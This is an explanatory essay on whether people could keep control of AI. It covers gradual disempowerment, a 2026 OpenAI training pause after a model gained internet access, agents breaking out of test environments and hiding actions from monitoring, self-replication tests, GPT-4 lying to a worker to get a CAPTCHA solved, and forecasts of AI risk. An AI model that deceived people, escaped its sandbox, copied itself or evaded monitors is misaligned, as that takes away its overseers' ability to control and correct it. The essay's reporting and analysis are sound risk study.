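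Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, gave the best-known account of where this could lead. In his scenario, as machines improve, people let them make more decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complicated for people to make. People can then no longer turn the machines off, because "turning them off would amount to suicide," even though nobody chose to hand over power and no machine seized it.

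In that passage Joy was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy had found it in a book by Ray Kurzweil, which named Kaczynski only on the next page. He called Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Five years later Weiner's report on robot soldiers attributed part of the passage to Joy himself.

The passage describes an extreme case, but people have already found it hard to give up a system they knew was faulty, even one with virtually no autonomy. In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system whose errors made it look as if branch managers had stolen money. Courts convicted more than 900 of them. A judge confirmed in 2019 that the software had faults, but the Post Office was still running its branches on Horizon in 2025 because it had no replacement ready.

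### Losing control gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and markets serve people partly because they need them. A state wants healthy, educated citizens because they pay taxes and serve in its army. Companies make what workers want because workers have wages to spend. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century.

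If AI does most of the work, the argument runs, this need disappears:

1. Companies that replace people with AI outcompete those that don't, and the same pressure reaches governments and the media.
2. People earn less from work, so what they want has less influence on what companies produce.
3. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.
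5. People end up unable to direct the economy or the state, and perhaps unable to afford land, energy or food.

This account doesn't require any machine to seek power or disobey anyone, so making each AI system do what its owner intends would not be enough to prevent the outcome. People might even be richer than before for a long time and notice little. Hans Moravec had expected something similar for robots. In a passage that Joy quotes, he wrote that competing robot industries would push the prices of matter, energy and space beyond what humans could afford, although governments could tax the industries and support people in style, "perhaps for a long while."

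The argument's weak point is its assumption that institutions serve people mainly because they need people's work. Pensioners do little paid work, but democratic governments try hard not to anger them because they vote. Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, since their governments can also manage without taxing workers much. Many are autocracies, but Norway is not, probably because it was a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive the loss of one incentive to serve people. However, oil never replaced Norway's soldiers, civil servants and police, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace all of these.

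*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points to another assumption, that AI will progress without interruption. People can interrupt that progress if they notice the harm in time and are willing to accept the resulting losses.

### Eleven days in September

Institutions sometimes withdraw machines that fail. California suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks after one of its driverless taxis dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023, and Cruise's owner later closed the service. AI companies faced a similar test in 2026.

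In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments so it could find and repair the weaknesses. The agents found several ways out. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

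A company facing fierce competition stopped some of its most valuable work because a machine had misbehaved, and the machine could not prevent the shutdown. This is evidence against Kaczynski's view.

The pause was also an easy case because it mainly inconvenienced OpenAI, which said that it had resumed training and "internal inference" (its own use of the models). Stopping a model that runs hospitals' appointments or companies' payrolls would hurt innocent people, who would object. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Earlier in the year, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in its systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI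 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

An off switch is also useless until someone knows there is a reason to press it. OpenAI did not trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until a week after it ended. In late July, agents that the UK AI Security Institute was testing acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to the institute's *Incident Report*, but the agents had already acted by then.

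### Programs that copy themselves

Unplugging a computer stops the program on it, but not a copy on someone else's computer. Joy worried most about robots and microscopic machines that could reproduce, because "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control." He considered copying on a computer network mostly a nuisance that could at worst bring the network down. That was a reasonable view in 2000, when fewer hospitals depended on a network to keep working.

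The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models on simplified versions of the tasks a program would have to complete to copy itself and keep the copies running. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 such tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

A model's chance of spreading across the internet is lower than those figures, because it would have to complete several stages in a row without anyone noticing. With a 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The models were also worst at the later stages. The AI Security Institute thought them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being told to. It uses its tests mainly to rule the ability out. A model that fails the separate tasks probably can't copy itself, but the institute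 does not claim that a model that passes them all can.

Later experiments came closer to the whole sequence. In May 2026 Palisade Research reported that AI models had broken into computers and copied themselves onto them, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026). On 12 October Anthropic published tests of whether fairly small models could spread among cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. The small models managed many of the steps but struggled to complete them all. Some stronger models completed them all in a simplified test with some of the security removed.

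Anthropic expects small models to be able to self-replicate by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* also reports the company saying that no fully autonomous program of this kind exists yet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the announcement, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the chance of it happening was unknown but not zero.

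A program that spread in this way would still depend on people for energy and repairs, but no longer on any particular person's permission. If it were running on a million ovens, the owners could unplug them, but they would first have to suspect that the program was there.

### Borrowed hands

A machine can pay people to do physical tasks that it cannot do itself, such as replacing a fuse. They need not know that a machine is paying them, since people often work for companies whose owners they have never met. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes a test in which the model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The model asked a worker on an online job site for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. The test shows that a person can be deceived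 into doing such a job, but because researchers were helping the model, it does not show that the model could have arranged the job alone.

AI agents are also getting easier access to money. The AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 publicly available tools that connect AI systems to financial services. It found that between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents make transactions rather than only read data. It also found that larger models were better at changing people's minds about politics in conversation.

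People whom a machine hires are less reliable than a robot arm. They ask questions, talk to their friends and sometimes go to the police, and banks can freeze the account used to pay them. A machine could probably get a few small jobs done by hiring people without attracting attention. But keeping a country's power stations running against its government's wishes would take many thousands of people who either didn't know the purpose of their work or agreed with it.

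### Where dependence protects people

Machines' dependence on people does not prevent accidental deaths, and the need for maintenance leads to many of them, as Layne's count of maintenance deaths showed. It also does not restrain an autonomous weapon, because the owners willingly charge, repair and authorise it. An agent acting without permission can use the electricity and computers that people already provide for its permitted work. People can switch the agent off, but only if someone is watching it.

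Because machines depend on people, it is very unlikely for now that they could kill nearly everyone and keep running. They would lose most of their electricity within days. But this would deter only a machine that planned that far ahead and had goals that depended on the future. A machine that pursued a short-term goal, or followed the orders of people who did not care about the consequences, could still kill nearly everyone before it stopped running.

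Dependence also gives machines no reason to leave people in charge. Farmers depend on their cows and look after them, but still control them. If machines ever took control, they would need power station staff to keep working.

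## Forecasts of when, then and now

Robots cannot yet keep a power station running without people. Around 2005, several people predicted when machines would fight, think or outgrow human control. Enough of the predicted dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

People can check a forecast only if it specifies which machine will do what, by what date, and how likely the forecaster thinks this is. The forecast "robots will kill people" had come true by 1979 if it includes factory accidents, but it still hasn't if it means an uprising. A forecast that something "could" happen by 2035 can't be wrong, because it also allows for the thing not happening.

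Forecast dates often change when other people repeat them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", which runs until 2036. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but the summary above the article changes this to "this decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, also quotes him correctly but then gives the end date as 2030.

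### Robot soldiers by 2015

The Pentagon predicted that robots would be a major American fighting force, hunting and killing enemies, in less than a decade, according to Weiner's 2005 article. Gordon Johnson, who led robotics work at the military's Joint Forces Command, said, "By 2015, we think we can do many infantry missions." A typical unit in the Army's Future Combat Systems programme was to have 2,245 soldiers and 151 robots. At a Navy laboratory in San Diego, a four-foot prototype with a gun for a right arm had already found and shot a Pepsi can.

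In 2015 no American infantry unit was fighting alongside robots that chose their own actions. Remotely piloted aircraft such as the Predator and Reaper had killed thousands of people by then. Counting them as robots makes the Pentagon's prediction look much more accurate, but not Johnson's, because he was talking about infantry.

Weiner also wrote that an armed bomb-disposal robot would be in Baghdad by April 2005. The Army sent three of the robots, called SWORDS, to Iraq in 2007, and there is no public record of them firing at anyone. The robots already worked in 2005, and the Army spent much of the delay on safety approval.

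An Army research official had predicted that within ten years convoys of robots would find their way through deep woods or dense cities. In January 2014 the Army and Lockheed Martin ran a convoy of driverless trucks past pedestrians and oncoming traffic in a mock town at a test site in Texas. The Army had not put such convoys into regular service by 2015.

A more modest forecast was more accurate. The Vindicator's *In Afghanistan, Iraq, robots save American lives* cited a Pentagon official who expected the Army to have 4,000 ground robots by the end of 2006, up from 2,400 a year earlier. P. W. Singer, who wrote a history of military robots, reported that the number more than doubled that year, so the official's guess was slightly low. The official was forecasting less than a year ahead, and factories were already making these remote-controlled machines.

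Robert Finkelstein, the head of a robotics company, warned the Pentagon that a robot able to look, think and fight like a soldier might not exist until 2035. His forecast was the most cautious among Weiner's sources and the hardest to disprove.

### A third of the fleet

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 106-398* set "a goal" of making a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft robotic by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles robotic by 2015. Remote-controlled machines count, so the military could have met both goals without any autonomy. Weiner overstated the law in writing that Congress had ordered the military in 2000 to make both changes within a decade.

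It met neither. The Vindicator reported in 2006 that Boeing would deliver the first of its new X-45 pilotless bombers the following month, but the Pentagon ended the joint Air Force and Navy programme behind it that year. The deep-strike fleet had no unmanned aircraft in 2010. Earlier X-45s had already flown and dropped a test bomb, so the fleet lacked them mainly because of a decision about what to buy.

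Cost was a large part of the problem for ground systems. Klein (2007), reporting on field training in Texas, put the Army's modernisation plan at $200 billion. Weiner put Future Combat Systems at $127 billion, although the two figures may not cover the same things. Defence secretary Robert Gates cancelled the Future Combat Systems vehicles in 2009.

The law's one-third target applied only to ground vehicles bought through that programme, and by 2015 there were none. Officials seem to have applied the target to ground combat vehicles in general. Heidi Shyu, who ran the Army's purchasing, said the Army would fall well short because the target was too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*.

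### Lizards, mice and monkeys

In *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected mass-produced robots that could do many different jobs to match the intelligence of a lizard around 2010, a mouse around 2020, a monkey around 2030 and a human around 2040.

In 2010 the robots in shops still did one job each. The mouse generation was supposed to learn from training. The robots that Physical Intelligence taught to wash pans in 2025 arguably fit that description, but they came about five years late and are not yet in shops.

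Moravec based his dates on computing power. He estimated that matching the human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second, and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. In 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for about $2,000 that does roughly 100 trillion calculations a second. Instructions and calculations are not quite the same, but Moravec was about right on hardware. The robots were late because the software to control a hand lagged behind the hardware.

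In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people conversing with it in writing couldn't tell it from a human. He dated the singularity to 2045, when machine intelligence would far exceed that of all humans and transform human life.

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast looks better than it did in 2005. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has a bet on a harder version of this test, in which each judge has two hours. The brain models he was counting on are still unfinished, so his forecast may come true on time but by a different method than he expected.

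Hugo de Garis, who built artificial brains for a living, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that people would go to war before the end of the century over whether to build godlike machines. He forecast billions of deaths, with people doing the killing on both sides, possibly before any such machine existed.

Rodney Brooks wrote in *Flesh and Machines* (2002) that the boundary between fantasy and reality would be torn apart within twenty years. It is hard to say whether this prediction came true.

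| Forecast | Due | What happened | Error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed ground robot in Baghdad | April 2005 | Three reached Iraq in 2007 | Too early | Safety approval |
| 4,000 Army ground robots | End of 2006 | Probably more | Slightly too low | Demand for bomb disposal |
| General-purpose robots at a lizard's level | About 2010 | Robots in shops did one job each | Too early | Software |
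| A third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned | 2010 | None | Too early | Policy |
| Robots do many infantry missions | 2015 | They did not | Too early | Software |
| Robot convoys in woods and cities | 2015 | A demonstration in a mock town | Too early | Software |
| A third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2015 | The Army fell far short | Too early | Cost, policy and software |
| Models of all brain regions | About 2025 | Unfinished | Too early | Knowledge of the brain |
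| Computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Passed a five-minute version in 2025 | Perhaps too late | Software improved faster than expected |
| Robot that thinks and fights like a soldier | 2035 | Not yet due | | |
| Robots at a human level | About 2040 | Not yet due | | |
| Singularity | 2045 | Not yet due | | |
| War over building godlike machines | 2100 | Not yet due | | |

Slow computers do not seem to have been the main cause of any of the missed forecasts. Robots that act in the physical world arrived later than people expected, but programs that work with words may have arrived earlier.

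This sample is small and biased. Newspapers print bold predictions, and many of Weiner's sources built robots or ran the programmes that funded them.

### Keeping score

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied a larger collection in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of 257 predictions about AI, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those put it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. If the expected date stays about twenty years away no matter when people write, they are probably guessing. Twenty years is soon enough to interest people and far enough away that few will remember the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no sign that they do.

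Their best-known claim was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts found in 2016 that the result came from a spreadsheet error, and both authors agreed. Their study therefore does not show whether experts know more than other people.

Armstrong later had volunteers grade predictions that Kurzweil published in 1999. They rated about two-fifths of the predictions for 2009 true or weakly true, and more than half of those for 2019 plainly false.

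Recent forecasts have often underestimated how quickly software would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that runs forecasting tournaments, asked people how likely AI was to perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median estimate was 8.6% among experts and 2.3% among superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in earlier contests. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on such short-term questions and their level of worry about extinction, so we cannot yet use that accuracy to tell whose long-term estimates to trust.

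Rodney Brooks made his forecasts much easier to check by publishing a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promising to score them every January until 2050, when he will be 95. He gave each one a year by which it will happen, a year before which it will not happen, or the label "not in my lifetime". He predicted that, before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Brooks stresses that Waymo's staff still help the cars remotely, but his prediction was probably too pessimistic.

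He also expected that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could handle the stairs and clutter of almost any American house before 2026, and that no affordable product would do so before 2035. The robots that clean unfamiliar kitchens move on wheels, so they could not climb the stairs.

Brooks's method favours cautious forecasters. A prediction that something will not happen before 2035 is wrong only if it happens sooner, so someone who predicts this about everything will be right about most things for years.

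### Dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest results, from answers given in December 2024, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026. AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year by which researchers thought this had a 50% chance of happening, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the survey.

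| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected date came 27 years closer in eight years. In the pattern that Armstrong and Sotala described, it would have stayed the same distance away.

The same survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. The gap makes little sense if people take both questions literally. A nurse's job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could do the job too. AI Impacts does not know the reason for the gap. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of licences, trade unions and patients who want a human nurse.

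*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such effects of wording among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the likelihood that people who work on AI are optimistic about it.

The result also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030. Analysts then have to fit a curve to each researcher's answers and merge the curves, and both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). As a simple example, if three researchers give 2030, 2040 and 2100 as their 50% dates, the middle answer is 2040 and the average is 2057.

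AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, but only about 10% replied. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The respondents answered before nearly all the progress in METR's table, so they might give earlier dates today.

Other forecasts use different definitions:

| Forecast | What has to exist | Middle date |
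|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a Turing test, does well on a school mathematics exam and learns a hard video game, among other things | August 2028 |
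| Metaculus, July 2026, "first general AI system" | One system that passes a longer Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a forecast. Its later question includes a physical task, so robots' trouble with socks is a reason to expect a later date. The institute's definition is much stricter in other ways, because an AI that does even one office job badly doesn't meet it.

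The experts gave an 80% chance that most members of their panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and 2050 is the median date if that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore only about 40% (80% × 50%), so the overall 50% date must be later.

A forecast of what a panel will say is easy to misread as the probability of an event. The average expert on the LEAP panel thought that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress best matched events. This is not a 23% probability of rapid progress, because if every expert were certain of that share, they would also be certain that most of the panel would not choose that scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* drew criticism for presenting the figure as a probability, and the institute corrected the wording.

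The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, gave the best-known early date. Its scenario *AI 2027* (2025) has AI outperforming the best human programmers by March 2027, and in one of its two endings AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. The scenario was not a median forecast, and the group later pushed its expected dates back by a few years. In an April 2026 update, it estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

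### From a day and a half to a month

Simple arithmetic is enough to extend METR's time horizons into the future. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success in February 2026, and a month of full-time work is about 167 hours.

1. 167 hours is 13.9 times 12 hours.
2. Getting there takes 3.8 doublings, because 2^3.8 is about 13.9.
3. At four months per doubling, roughly the recent rate, this takes about 15 months and ends around May 2027.
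4. At seven months, roughly the average from 2019 to 2025, it takes about 27 months and ends in spring 2028.

The forecast date depends less on the starting horizon than on how fast the horizon doubles. If the true horizon in February was only 6 hours, reaching the same point would take one more doubling, or four to seven months longer.

The required success rate matters more. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was about 3.4 doublings longer than its 80% horizon. If that gap stays the same, AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time around July 2028 at the faster rate, and in spring 2030 at the slower one. Even then, employers might not trust AI with these tasks, because it would still fail one in five.

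The trend might not continue. It would slow if companies could no longer keep increasing their spending on computing, and it might speed up if AI took over more of the research. Governments could also intervene. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. METR would need longer tasks to find out whether the forecast had come true.

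Even a correct extrapolation estimates only when a program will be able to complete half of a set of long, clearly specified tasks, mostly in programming, and not when it will become dangerous. An attack on a country's hospitals might take a skilled person a month, but the program would also need access to the hospitals and a reason to attack them, and it would succeed only if nobody stopped it in time. Defenders could use the same program to find and repair the hospitals' weak points first. Nobody has measured a doubling time for any of these other factors.

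Machines can also become dangerous long before they can do tasks such as programming. The vehicle that killed Robert Williams in 1979 could not program, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia only needed to recognise a target.

### Estimates of mass death

AI Impacts asks researchers how likely it is that future progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

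In the 2023 survey, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the December 2024 survey, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The means are higher because a few respondents gave very large answers. The question has no deadline. It also covers a future in which nobody dies but people permanently lose control, so a researcher who answers 10% may think extinction is much less likely than that.

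Researchers disagree widely about the risk. A quarter of them put it at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues found that 38% to 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, depending on the wording of the question.

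Estimates also depend on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard University, the audience's mean estimate before the discussion was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. People who go to an event about extinction are probably more worried about it than most, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

Other groups have asked about different events. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study led by MIT researchers, 272 experts rated 24 risks over several rounds and saw each other's reasoning between rounds.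 Only nine of them worked at a leading AI company.

Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

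| Who | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe loss of control | No date | Median 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | At least a tenth of humanity killed | 2030 | 0.3% |
| The same experts | The same | 2050 | 2% |
| Experts in the MIT study, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, or losses over $100 billion, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of civilisation, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
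| Hubinger, 2026 | All humans killed | 2036 | Over 10% |
| Hinton, 2026 | All humans killed | 2036 | About 10% |
| Williams, 2026 | Extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | 2029 | 70% |
| Irving | Extinction | No date given | About 50% |

The figures for 2030 differ by a factor of about 70, but they hardly contradict each other because they define catastrophe differently. Under the MIT study's definition, given in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an AI system that caused $100 billion of damage and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts would count only events that killed at least about 800 million people. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* describes the MIT figure as the chance of "mass casualties or losses exceeding $100 billion", which a hurried reader could easily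 remember as the chance of mass casualties alone.

Hubinger and the institute's experts do disagree. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year if the risk stays constant, while 2% by 2050 is less than 0.1% a year. Hubinger's annual estimate is more than ten times as high, even though it is for everyone dying and theirs is for a tenth of humanity dying.

Some people reject the numbers altogether. Shendruk objects that no data support them and that a percentage makes a personal opinion sound scientific. It's true that nobody can count past extinctions caused by AI the way an insurer counts car crashes. But people who refuse to give a number still have to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction, and "a small chance" could mean anything from 10% to one in a million.

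CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, who dismisses such scenarios as science fiction that helps AI companies recruit. It also quotes Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic to warn about extinction, as saying that specific scenarios are "very difficult" to convey. A forecaster who can't describe how an event would happen may still be right that it will, but other people can't check the steps leading to it.

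Asking language models for a forecast does not help much, because they learned from text that includes people's estimates and may be repeating them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their typical answer was about 10%, the same as the researchers' latest median.

Waiting until 2036 will not show which forecast is right either. Hubinger's estimate of about a 10% risk implies a 90% chance that humanity survives until then, while an estimate of 0.5% implies a 99.5% chance. Nobody could score the forecasts if humanity died out, and survival would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1 (0.995/0.9), which is almost no evidence.
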